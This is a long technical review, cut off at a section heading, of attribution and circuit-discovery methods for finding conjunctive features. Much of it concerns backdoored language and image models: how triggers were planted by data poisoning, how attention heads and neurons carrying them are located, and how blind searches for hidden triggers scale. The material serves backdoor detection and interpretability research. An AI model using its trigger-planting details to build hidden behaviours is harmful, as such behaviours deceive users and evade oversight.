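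Tan and colleagues show that when scores are noisy, the number of masks needed for k keys grows roughly as 4^k with a greedy tree and 2^k with the best possible tree. Ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, three keys require 64 masks with the greedy tree and 8 with the best tree, while ten keys require about a million and 1,024.

The trees must also be deep enough, because a sum of trees of depth at most five can't represent a joint effect of more than five features. ProxySPEX can use deeper trees, but a tree of depth ten can have up to 4^10, or about a million, nonzero coefficients.

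ProxySHAP, the 2026 successor by Thies and colleagues, removes this second obstacle. It calculates interaction scores directly from the ends of the branches, without the Fourier transform, so it can handle deep trees, and it scales to inputs with more than 1,000 features. It also samples set sizes evenly, so about 2,500 of 27,700 masks contain the complete trigger, instead of 27. However, a mask that contains ten given keys usually also contains most of the other words, which makes ordinary words look relevant. In a long prompt, a pure ten-key trigger would fire in 18 per cent of the masks that keep a given key and in 17 per cent of those that keep a given inert word.

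ProxySHAP still grows its trees greedily, so parity remains a problem. Thies and colleagues also tested a linear surrogate with a separate term for every group up to a chosen size. It can represent a short parity, but it requires listing all those groups, which these methods were designed to avoid.

Using larger features can also make a long conjunction easier to find. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that interactions in language models are sparse and notes that the features need not be single tokens. If ten keys are spread over three sentences, masking whole sentences turns a ten-key conjunction into a three-key one, and one random mask in eight keeps all three sentences. One can then search those sentences for the individual words.

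## Tests on models with planted triggers and shortcuts

Nobody knows exactly which features a network uses on an ordinary review or photograph, so insertion scores on ordinary images can't show whether an attribution method found the right ones. Researchers therefore train a network to respond to features they have chosen, then check whether attribution methods identify those features.

### Shortcuts in text classifiers

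In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in networks that classify text. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but may fail elsewhere, such as reading the rating "3 out of 10" and ignoring the rest of the review. They used BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. The texts were sentences from film reviews (SST2), full reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not (Toxicity).

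The shortcuts use invented tokens that don't occur in the original texts:

- *Single token.* "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- *Token in context.* "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token, the context token, is also present.
- *Ordered pair.* "#0" and "#1" both appear, and the one that comes first gives the label.

The last two are meant to be conjunctions of two keys. Bastings and colleagues enlarged each data set by 20 per cent with shortcut examples. They also put only one of the two tokens into some of the original texts and left the labels unchanged, so that a network relying on one token would make mistakes in training.

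Each network was tested on new texts that all contained a shortcut, to check that the network used it. The networks labelled at least 99.7 per cent of these texts correctly. Networks trained only on the original data got 50 per cent, no better than guessing, so the rest of the text didn't indicate the label.

They then measured how well several attribution methods ranked the planted tokens. Precision is the share of planted tokens among the top k in the ranking, where k is the number planted. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find them all. If one of two planted tokens comes first and the other 150th, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 150.

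Two of the methods use the gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a token. The L2 norm is the size of a token's gradient. Gradient-times-input multiplies the gradient by the token's numbers and adds up the results, so scores can be negative. LIME fits a linear formula to the network's outputs on copies of the input with random tokens masked, and its scores can also be negative. The table gives precision, with mean rank in brackets.

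| Method, network and texts | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input, LSTM, IMDB | 1.00 (1) | 0.35 (212) | 0.81 (24) |
| L2 norm, LSTM, IMDB | 1.00 (1) | 0.50 (22) | 0.52 (50) |
| Random order, LSTM, IMDB | 0.00 (120) | 0.01 (161) | 0.01 (162) |
| LIME, BERT, SST2 | 0.98 (1) | 0.88 (7) | 0.77 (5) |
| LIME, BERT, Toxicity | 1.00 (1) | 0.59 (77) | 0.78 (21) |
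| L2 norm, BERT, IMDB | 0.99 (1) | 0.87 (2) | 0.96 (2) |
| L2 norm, BERT, Toxicity | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (2) |

A method that finds a one-token shortcut perfectly can therefore do badly when the network relies on two tokens. The L2 norm worked well on BERT for every shortcut and data set, with a precision of at least 0.87, but on the LSTM it typically found only one of the two tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections let information bypass some of the processing in each layer. Each result comes from a single trained network, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

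### Why one key ends up at the bottom

Bastings and colleagues point out that a method can consistently rank one key near the top and the other far down. On the LSTM, gradient-times-input gave the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB a mean rank of 212, worse than the 161 from a random order. A method that treated the second key like any ordinary word would do no worse than random, so gradient-times-input seems to systematically push a key down the ranking.

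LIME's results on SST2 fit the same explanation. If LIME always ranked at least one key in the top two, a precision of 0.88 means that it ranked both there for 76 per cent of the texts. A mean rank of 7 would then put the other key in about 23rd place in the remaining 24 per cent, which is the very bottom of the ranking, since the sentences average 20 tokens before the keys are added.

A token ranks at the bottom of a signed ranking if it seems to count against the prediction. The context token could do so because it appears with both labels. Suppose the network tends to predict label 1 when the context token appears without "#0", but "#0" reverses this. In a text with "#0" and label 0, the context token then supports the prediction when "#0" is present and counts against it when "#0" is masked. If the second effect is larger, the token's average effect is negative, much like that of "fails"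 in "never fails". The L2 norm avoids this error because it has no sign, though some researchers had considered the lack of a sign a reason not to use it.

More maskings wouldn't solve the problem. Increasing LIME's maskings from 1,000 to 3,000 per text raised its precision on BERT for the Toxicity token-in-context shortcut only from 0.58 to 0.59, and changing the filler made no difference. The original text doesn't seem to be the cause either, since Bastings and colleagues got very similar results with texts in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label.

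The network's response to each key is a more likely cause. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, cite a proof that LIME gives every word in a pure conjunction the same weight. If LIME ranks one key first and the other last, the network probably doesn't respond to them as interchangeable parts of a conjunction.

### Whether the network learned a conjunction

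The accuracy test doesn't settle this, because every text in it contains the complete shortcut. A network that used only "#0" or "#1", without the context token, would also get 100 per cent, as would one that used only the first token of an ordered pair. The single tokens in the training data discourage both, and the L2 norm's results on BERT suggest that the context token affects that network. But the direct check is to measure the output with each key alone, as Huang and colleagues did for their two-part triggers.

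Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When One Modality Rules Them All*, show that attempts to plant a conjunctive trigger can fail badly. They put backdoors in InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images according to written instructions. One part of the trigger was in the image, such as a pair of eyeglasses, and the other was in the instruction, such as the word "anonymous". In the "AND" version of the training data, every poisoned example contained both parts.

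They measured how much closer the output was to the attacker's chosen image than to the normal result. They report the Shapley value of each key and the interaction between the two. With two keys, the effect of one key alone is its Shapley value minus half the interaction. The table gives these single-key effects for models trained with 5 per cent poisoned data.

| Image key and text key | Image key alone | Text key alone | Both keys |
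|---|---|---|---|
| white box, "mignneko" | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| eyeglasses, "anonymous" | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| stop sign, "latte coffee" | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The text key alone triggered the behavior. The interaction was slightly or moderately negative in all 18 settings that Wang and colleagues report, including those trained on "AND" data. Huang and colleagues' model likewise learned a one-word trigger when its training data included no partial triggers. An attribution method that returned only the text key in Wang and colleagues' settings would be right, but it would score lower on a benchmark that counted both keys as the correct answer.

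Lopardo and Garreau avoid this uncertainty by explaining simple programs whose rules they wrote themselves. One program labels a review as positive if it contains both "very" and "good". LIME gives the two words equal weight, but *Anchors* can drop "very" from its explanation if the review repeats that word. The explanation includes both words when "very" occurs four times, but only "good" when "very" occurs five times.

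This happens because the version of *Anchors* they tested masks each word outside the rule with a probability of one half, and treats repeated words separately. With four copies of "very", at least one survives 1 − 1/2⁴ = 93.75 per cent of the time, just below the 95 per cent precision that an anchor needs. With five copies, the figure is 96.9 per cent, so "good" alone qualifies as an anchor. LIME avoids this by masking all copies of a word together.

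Another of their rules accepts a review that contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad". When a review contains all three words, LIME scores all of them, with "good" highest, while *Anchors* returns only "good" and misses the trigger formed by "not" and "bad".

### A benchmark built on image backdoors

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) presents BackX, a benchmark that uses backdoors in image classifiers to test which attribution methods are accurate. The paper sets four conditions for a reliable test: it should leave the network being explained unchanged, use inputs similar to those the network was trained on, have a known correct answer, and use a metric that responds to small changes in the attribution. Tests that retrain the network on masked images break the first condition, and tests that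 mask pixels with zeros or noise break the second.

BackX starts with a triggered image and its clean original. An attribution method ranks the pixels of the triggered image, and the benchmark replaces the highest-ranked ones with the matching pixels from the original. It then measures three things:

- *Attack success rate*, which is how often the network still gives the attacker's label. Lower is better.
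- *Trigger recall*, which is the share of the trigger's pixels that the method selected.
- *Fractional change*, which is how far the scores of the attacker's class and the true class return to their values on the clean image.

The third metric guards against methods that merely disrupt the network. Such a method might lower the score of the attacker's class without restoring the true class.

Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and larger photographs (ImageNet), using a visible watermark as the trigger. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10. Methods that add up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one did best on GTSRB and were more consistent across data sets. Methods based on coarse maps of the network's internal activity generally did worst. Ignoring the sign of the score improved the results of gradient methods,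 as with the L2 norm on BERT. Making the watermark more visible didn't make it easier to find.

Yang and colleagues excluded LIME, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) and occlusion (which masks one patch at a time) because they considered them unreliable and computationally demanding. BackX therefore has no results for the masking methods that matter most here, and it doesn't include forward greedy selection.

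It also doesn't establish whether its triggers are conjunctive. A watermark covers many pixels, but the network may need all of them, any half, or only a few. Each training example contains a whole trigger or none, so the training data don't determine how the network responds to part of one.

The meaning of the metrics depends on how many of a trigger's pixels the network needs. Suppose a trigger has ten pixels and the network needs all of them. A method that finds one pixel stops the attack, so it gets the best possible score on attack success rate with a recall of only 10 per cent. If any five pixels are enough, the method has to find six to stop the attack. As with greedy removal, disarming a trigger is easier than identifying it. Plotting attack success against recall for each trigger would show roughly how many pixels the network needs.

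Some of the triggers do seem to need many pixels at once. Yang and colleagues also tested invisible triggers that differ from image to image, but left out ImageNet because restoring randomly chosen pixels easily stopped the attack there. If a few of the trigger's pixels were enough for the attack, random restoration would be less likely to stop it. However, random restoration would also easily stop an attack whose trigger was faint and barely worked in the first place.

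A defence for text classifiers can also disarm a trigger without identifying all of it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, trained BERT classifiers with the trigger sentence "I watched this 3D movie." Their method scores each token's contribution to the prediction and masks those above a threshold, along with suspicious words found in the training data. On SST2 it identified 44 per cent of the trigger's tokens, and the attack success rate fell from 100 to 43 per cent. On news articles it identified 80 per cent, and the success rate fell below 2 per cent. These recall figures count every token in the trigger sentence as a key, whether or not the network needs it.

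### Tracing a conditional backdoor to its training examples

Another way to investigate a trigger is to look for the training examples that taught it to the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for a two-key backdoor in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, with unusually good controls. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on multiple-choice science questions. They trained it to give a wrong answer only if the question was labelled "Review Set" and a note mentioned a "calibration protocol".

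The 5,000 training examples included 500 poisoned ones with both keys and a wrong answer. Another 500 had the calibration note but the label "Practice Set", and kept the right answer. The remaining 4,000 had no note, and half of them were labelled "Review Set". The model could therefore learn that neither key alone was enough to trigger a wrong answer. Each key also ended in one of four interchangeable words, such as "Alpha" or "Beta", so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed string.

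Li and colleagues then tested the same 500 new questions in all four combinations of label and note. The model gave the planted wrong answer 80.9 per cent of the time with both keys, but answered about 94 per cent of questions correctly with either key alone. This confirms that the model learned a conjunction, which the accuracy test on the text shortcuts could not confirm.

The attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to the behaviour. GradSim compares the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the behaviour in the finished model. TracIn makes the same comparison at several points during training and adds up the results. Both need a number that represents the behaviour, and Li and colleagues tried four:

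- the loss (a measure of prediction error) averaged over the whole response
- the loss averaged over the explanation that precedes the answer
- the logit of the answer letter
- the answer margin, which is that logit minus the highest logit among the other choices

The table shows how well the methods separated the poisoned examples from the rest, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.1. The last column shows how often TracIn wrongly flagged the harmless "Practice Set" examples that had the note.

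| Measure of behaviour | TracIn | GradSim | Harmless examples flagged by TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss over whole response | 0.481 | 0.092 | 2.9% |
| Loss over explanation | 0.104 | 0.090 | 11.8% |
| Answer logit | 0.872 | 0.221 | 0.1% |
| Answer margin | 0.782 | 0.180 | 0.2% |

The measure matters because a poisoned response gives the correct explanation and then the wrong answer letter. The explanation loss leaves that letter out, so it contains almost no information about the backdoor. The whole-response loss includes the letter but mixes it with many tokens that the backdoor doesn't affect. The explanation loss worked better than the answer margin in a companion experiment, in which some training examples had a correct answer but an explanation copied from another question. GradSim scored 0.596 at finding those examples with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin.

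The same choice arises when attributing behaviour to input features. If the value function uses the perplexity of a long response, small changes in the probabilities of all the other words could hide a key's effect on one word. Scoring that word is better if the investigator knows which word is wrong.

A simpler method ranked training examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to that of the triggered question. It scored 0.492 but flagged 21.2 per cent of the harmless examples that contained the calibration note, twice as many as random selection did. It seems to have responded partly to the note alone, which is only one of the two keys, and this failure resembles that of greedy selection.

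Retraining confirmed that TracIn had found the cause. Li and colleagues retrained the model without the 500 examples that TracIn ranked highest using the answer logit. About 84 per cent of these examples were poisoned. The backdoor's success rate fell from 80.9 to 5.3 per cent, almost the same as the 5.0 per cent after removing all the poisoned examples. The results also held for Gemma-2-9B, but Llama-3.1-8B learned the backdoor less well, and TracIn scored only 0.464 on that model.

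This approach needs the training data, and TracIn also needs copies of the model saved during training. The query also needs to pair a triggered question with its planted wrong answer. When Li and colleagues used other combinations of question and target answer, no measure scored above 0.309. The approach produces a list of training examples rather than keys, but comparing the poisoned examples with the harmless ones would probably reveal both keys.

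### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare forward greedy selection directly with interaction methods on a trained network with a planted trigger of two or more keys. Predictions about how greedy selection fails on such triggers therefore rest on theory, worked examples and indirect evidence.

Several experiments come close to testing whether greedy attribution misses conjunctive triggers. Bastings and colleagues used trained networks and two-key shortcuts, but they tested only methods that score each token separately and left interaction methods to future work. *Learning to Explain* (2018) trained networks on the exactly-one rule with two features. DeepLIFT (which traces the output back through the network), SHAP and L2X, which the paper introduced, found the features best, but the comparison did not include forward greedy selection.

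Other tests use formulas instead of trained networks. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) measures how accurately different estimators recover interaction scores from a sum of 50 random conjunctions among 30 features. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) includes a greedy search, which found groups of interacting features almost as well as an exact search. But the greedy search uses a test for interactions to group features, so its success isn't evidence that forward greedy selection would find a conjunctive trigger.

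A direct test would need to measure the network's behaviour for every subset of the keys, to show whether a method that leaves out a key has made an error or the network doesn't use that key. It would also need decoys of known strength, since greedy selection's success depends on whether the keys or the decoys add more at first. Each method should get the same number of model runs.

A test should also check for false alarms. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) is a benchmark for methods that look for interactions between personal attributes in language models' answers. Some of its data sets have no planted interaction, so any interaction a method reports there is an error. The equivalent for triggers is a network in which each key adds a fixed amount to the output. The backdoored chat models of Tong and colleagues would be a good place to start, because the separate effects of their keys are already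 known.

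## Conjunctions between a network's internal components

Components inside a network can also have an effect only in combination, and researchers look for these combinations with much the same tests. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Components take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so researchers can draw the model as a graph whose edges connect the components. A circuit is a part of this graph that produces a particular behaviour, and circuit discovery is the search for circuits.

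*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a greedy search method that applies backward elimination to edges. It works back from the output and cuts each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold.

### Noising and denoising

Cutting an edge, like masking a word, requires a filler to put in its place. This is usually the activation (the numbers a component outputs) from a similar prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour. For example, GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Alice" gives a corrupted prompt, where nothing makes "Mary" a likelier answer than "John".

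Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two ways to combine the runs:

- *Noising* runs the model on the clean prompt and overwrites some activations with corrupted ones. It shows which components the behaviour needs.
- *Denoising* runs the model on the corrupted prompt and overwrites some activations with clean ones. It shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour.

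Let f(S) be the score when the components in S have clean activations and the rest have corrupted ones. Noising one component measures its leave-one-out score, and denoising one component measures its marginal gain at the empty set, which forward greedy selection computes in its first step.

The choice of corrupted prompt limits which components either test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people, but it misses those that detect that the answer is a country, because they behave the same in both runs. Similarly, if a corrupted prompt removes only one key of a two-key trigger, a component that detects only the other key has the same activation in both runs and scores zero.

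### What the two tests find in an AND gate

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a small model of a conjunction. Two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, each output 1 normally and 0 when corrupted. A third component outputs

B = ReLU(A₁ + A₂ − 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. B is therefore 1 if both heads are active and 0 otherwise.

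1. *Noising.* Both heads start at 1, so B = 1. Setting either head to 0 lowers B to 0, so noising finds both.
2. *Greedy denoising.* Both heads start at 0, so B = 0. Setting A₁ to 1 leaves B at 0, so the search judges A₁ irrelevant and leaves it at 1. Setting A₂ to 1 then raises B to 1, so the search records A₂ alone. If it tests the heads in the other order, it records only A₁.
3. *Linear estimation under denoising.* This method saves time by estimating each head's effect from the gradient instead of testing it. With both heads at 0, the number inside the ReLU is −1, where the function is flat. Both gradients are zero, so the method finds neither head.

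In the last case, restoring either head alone has no effect, so the failure would occur even without the approximation. Greedy denoising misses the first head it tests and finds the second only because it leaves the first restored. With a longer conjunction, it would find only the last component tested.

Linear estimation finds both heads under noising because the ReLU's gradient is nonzero when both heads are at 1. The method could fail if B reached its maximum before the heads were fully active. The gradient would then be zero in the clean run too, although removing either head would still stop the behaviour.

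*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) gives an exact formula for the interaction between two edges, which methods that use only first derivatives at one point don't measure. The interaction equals a second derivative accumulated over all strengths of the changes to the two edges. This derivative measures how the effect of changing one edge varies with the other.

For an OR gate, where either head is enough, the results are reversed because adding and removing are duals. The table also includes learned masks, which optimise the choice of all edges together with a penalty for keeping too many.

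| Method | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | both | one | one | both |
| Linear estimation | both | none | none | both |
| Learned masks | both | one | one | both |

Chen and colleagues call a third type the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately. All the methods find both of its inputs in either direction.

### How components respond to each other's removal

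Changing one component can change every later component that reads from it, whereas masking one word leaves the other words unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds when both words are present. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the representations of the two words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of combining the words. Denoising can therefore find where a conjunction is completed but miss its parts.

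Later components can also compensate for damage to earlier ones. In GPT-2's circuit for the Mary and John task, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. If a researcher disables them, backup heads copy the name instead. Noising therefore underestimates the original heads' importance, as it does with any OR gate.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly this can distort a ranking. Under ordinary noising, the backups had an effect of 0.74 and the original name movers only 0.14. When the researchers also held randomly chosen later components at their clean values, so that these couldn't compensate, the original name movers ranked first, with an effect of 1.16 against 0.60 for the backups.

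Their method, JuntaLearner, scores sets of heads instead of single heads. It draws random sets, corrupts all the heads in a set together, and becomes more likely to draw heads from sets with large effects. The sets start large and shrink during training. On all three models tested, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-8B, starting with large sets gave better results than using single heads throughout. With noising, testing sets should help most with finding backups, since removing heads one at a time already finds the members of a pure conjunction.

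### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues looked for all three gates in GPT-2 small, using three tasks:

- naming the right person, as in the Mary and John example
- completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year
- completing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves"

They used ACDC for greedy search, EAP for linear estimation and EdgePruning for learned masks. Each normally uses noising, so they added a denoising version and combined the two. For ACDC, they added the changes in output from noising and denoising before applying the threshold. For EAP, they added the two gradient estimates, and for EdgePruning, they averaged two separately trained masks.

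Comparing the noising and denoising circuits is also a way to sort edges by gate type. Edges found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. To check these labels, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

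The sorting is still approximate. If the noising circuit has many more edges than the denoising circuit, the rule labels some ADDER edges as AND, so Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits about the same size. Even when the circuits are the same size, greedy denoising finds one edge of each AND gate, as in the small model. Noising finds that edge too, so the rule wrongly labels it as ADDER.

Chen and colleagues then ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted how many edges differed between each pair of resulting circuits. The table shows how much larger the average count was with noising alone than with the combined procedure on the Mary and John task.

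| Edges in circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the extra variation to OR gates. Noising keeps only one edge of each OR gate. Which edge it keeps depends on the search order in ACDC and on the starting values of the masks in EdgePruning. EAP finds no OR edges under noising, so it lacks this source of variation. For EdgePruning, some of the improvement may come from averaging two masks, which tends to reduce random variation even without OR gates.

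In the circuits that ACDC found for the Mary and John task, AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For example, the name movers needed input both from heads that detect a repeated pattern and from heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, which suggests that these heads are interchangeable. This evidence comes from one task in one small model and relies on an earlier study's description of what each head does.

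The apparent frequency of conjunctions depends on the method used to find them. ACDC found about equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EdgePruning found far more ADDER edges. EdgePruning favours edges with large individual effects, and each edge of an AND gate gets only a share of the gate's effect. If a two-edge gate contributes 0.8 to the output, each edge counts for 0.4, so EdgePruning is more likely to discard it.

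Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined procedure hardly improves faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the model's output on its own. Their theory predicts this, because reproducing a behaviour takes every edge of an AND gate but only one edge of an OR gate, and noising already finds these edges. EAP's circuits did become more faithful, because EAP misses OR gates entirely when used with noising alone. The combined procedure mainly improves completeness. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model's performance more than removing the noising circuit did, because fewer backups remained.

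The requirements are reversed for breaking a behaviour. Removing one edge of each AND gate is enough, but every edge of each OR gate has to be removed. *CLUE* (2025) uses this distinction to make models forget specific information. It treats ADDER gates as OR gates in the circuit to be forgotten, so that all their edges have to be removed, and as AND gates in the circuit to be preserved, so that all their edges have to stay.

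### Interactions between attention heads in Llama

ProxySPEX can also search for interactions between components, because its decision trees are fitted only to which features were present and what score resulted. Butler and colleagues applied it to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history as the score.

The model has 32 layers of 32 heads each. Butler and colleagues studied three groups of three layers, near the start, middle and end of the model, so each group had 96 heads. For each group, they switched off random sets of heads, scaled up the output of the remaining heads to compensate, and measured accuracy. They did this 5,000 times per group, which took about two and a half hours on one chip.

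They then used the results to choose which heads to keep when pruning the model to a given number of heads. ProxySPEX's choices gave higher accuracy on the 111 remaining questions than an additive surrogate's, in all three groups and at every level of pruning tested. These choices also did better than the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for a much larger share of the variation in ProxySPEX's surrogate in the later layers than in the early ones. Heads in the same layer can't read each other's outputs, so these interactions must arise where later parts of the model combine those outputs.

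The pruning results show that accounting for interactions helps predict which heads the model can do without. They don't show how many interactions are conjunctions, because the measure of variation squares each coefficient and so treats redundancy and cooperation alike. Setting heads' outputs to zero can also put the model in states that never occur in normal use, and some interactions may arise only in those states.

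### Finding the heads behind a backdoor

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for the attention heads that carry out planted behaviours. They tested Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three backdoors: a wrong news category, a fixed refusal and harmful answers. Their method, BkdAttr, has three main steps for finding the heads:

1. Average each head's activation at the last token over prompts that contain the trigger.
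2. Run the model on prompts without the trigger, replace one head's activation with its average from step 1, and measure how much more likely the planted response becomes.
3. Rank the heads by this increase, then switch off the highest-ranked ones together on prompts with the trigger.

The method therefore scores heads one at a time but tests them together. The score in step 2 uses denoising, since it restores one part of the triggered run. The ranking is like the first step of forward greedy selection, with no update after each pick, so a head that works only in combination with others scores near zero. *SafeSeek*, a later paper with the same first author, describes the score as the effect of removing a head from a triggered run. That would be noising, which would find such heads, but it isn't the formula in the 2025 paper.

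The table shows how often the planted behaviour appeared, as a percentage, after Yu and colleagues switched off the highest-ranked heads.

| Model and backdoor | No heads off | 1 head | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong category | 100.0 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama-2, harmful answers | 75.8 | 60.9 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
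| Qwen2.5, wrong category | 91.9 | 90.3 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5, harmful answers | 78.9 | 75.0 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 |

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the paper's 2026 version for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), repeats the headline result that removing about 3 per cent of heads cuts the attack's success rate by over 90 per cent. The table shows this result in two of the six cases.

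Yu and colleagues conclude that the heads "must function collectively", because removing a few often does little. But if the behaviour needed all of these heads, as in an AND gate, removing any one would stop it. The slow decline looks more like redundancy, or separate contributions that add up until they pass a threshold. The top 32 could also omit heads that the behaviour needs, because the ranking undervalues heads that have little effect alone. Ranking heads by noising on triggered prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

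In another test, Yu and colleagues summed the average activations of the top 32 heads and inserted the total into one layer on prompts without the trigger. This raised the rate of the planted behaviour from zero to between 27 and 100 per cent, while sums from random heads raised it to at most 7 per cent. The heads can produce the behaviour together. But the joint test counts responses while the single-head scores measure probabilities, so the results don't show whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

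Even the joint tests may overstate how well the method removes a backdoor. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the refusal experiments. With 32 heads switched off, Llama-2 gave the exact planted refusal to about 65 per cent of new prompts. But many of its other answers were reworded refusals, such as ones beginning "We are sorry", and counting these raised the rate to about 99 per cent. Switching off heads also made both models worse at answering ordinary prompts.

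Scores for individual features can be too high as well as too low. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used gradients to score internal features one at a time in models with a backdoor that makes them answer in French. In late layers, a feature can be an internal decoy, scoring highly because it helps produce French text even if changing it doesn't control the backdoor.

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses components jointly, by training masks over all of them. One mask is trained to find components whose removal stops the planted behaviour without harming normal answers. Another is trained to find a small circuit that can produce the planted behaviour by itself. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a refusal backdoor, removing 0.42 per cent of neurons cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to 0 on familiar types of prompt and to 0.4 per cent on others. Accuracy on a set of maths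 problems fell only from 72.5 to 72.0 per cent. When the mask could remove only whole attention heads, it removed 3.6 per cent of them and left success rates of 6.6 per cent on familiar types of prompt and 14.4 per cent on others.

That is a much larger reduction than *Backdoor Attribution* achieved on refusals by removing a similar share of heads. However, the models and triggers differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing heads jointly.

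The sizes of the two masks are also consistent with a conjunction, because breaking a conjunction takes fewer components than completing it. In the Llama model, the circuit that reproduced the refusal by itself contained about 1.7 per cent of the neurons, four times as many as had to be removed to stop the refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit contained about 6.8 per cent of the neurons, and removing about 0.18 per cent stopped the refusal. But the gap could exist without a conjunction, because the circuit also needs components for producing any text at all, and the training penalised the sizes of the two masks differently.

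## Searching for a trigger when no triggered input is available

The methods described so far, including those that look for attention heads, start from a prompt that sets off the behaviour. An auditor who suspects a hidden behaviour but has never seen it has no such prompt. If a prompt lacks part of the trigger, masking can't add it, so for a pure conjunction every marginal gain, interaction score and Fourier coefficient is zero. If a method then reports no interactions, its result is correct for that prompt but doesn't reveal the trigger.

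Without a triggered input, the auditor has to try new prompts. If the keys have no leak, a prompt with two of three keys scores the same as a prompt with none. A failed test rules out the combinations in that prompt but doesn't show which to try next.

### How many prompts a blind search needs

A long prompt tests many combinations at once. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each prompt contains 1,000 different tokens, and the behaviour appears whenever all the keys are somewhere in the prompt. The vocabulary contains about 1.25 billion pairs of tokens, and each prompt contains 499,500 of them. Covering every pair therefore takes at least 1.25 billion / 499,500, or about 2,500 prompts. For k keys the minimum is

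C(50,000, k) / C(1,000, k)

which is slightly more than 50^k.

| Keys | Minimum number of prompts to cover every combination | Random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of setting off one trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 150 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 380,000 |
| 5 | 316 million | 950 million |
| 10 | 10^17 | 3 × 10^17 |

Reaching the minimum number of prompts would require never repeating a combination of tokens across prompts, which is rarely possible. For pairs, a simple scheme comes within a factor of two of the minimum. It splits the vocabulary into 100 blocks of 500 tokens and makes one prompt from each pair of blocks, for a total of 4,950 prompts.

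Under these assumptions, a blind search for a short trigger is practical. Searching for a three-key trigger takes at least about three times the 43,008 runs that SPEX uses to explain one 1,000-token prompt. Once a prompt triggers the behaviour, backward elimination can isolate the keys in 1,000 more runs.

### How real prompts change the count

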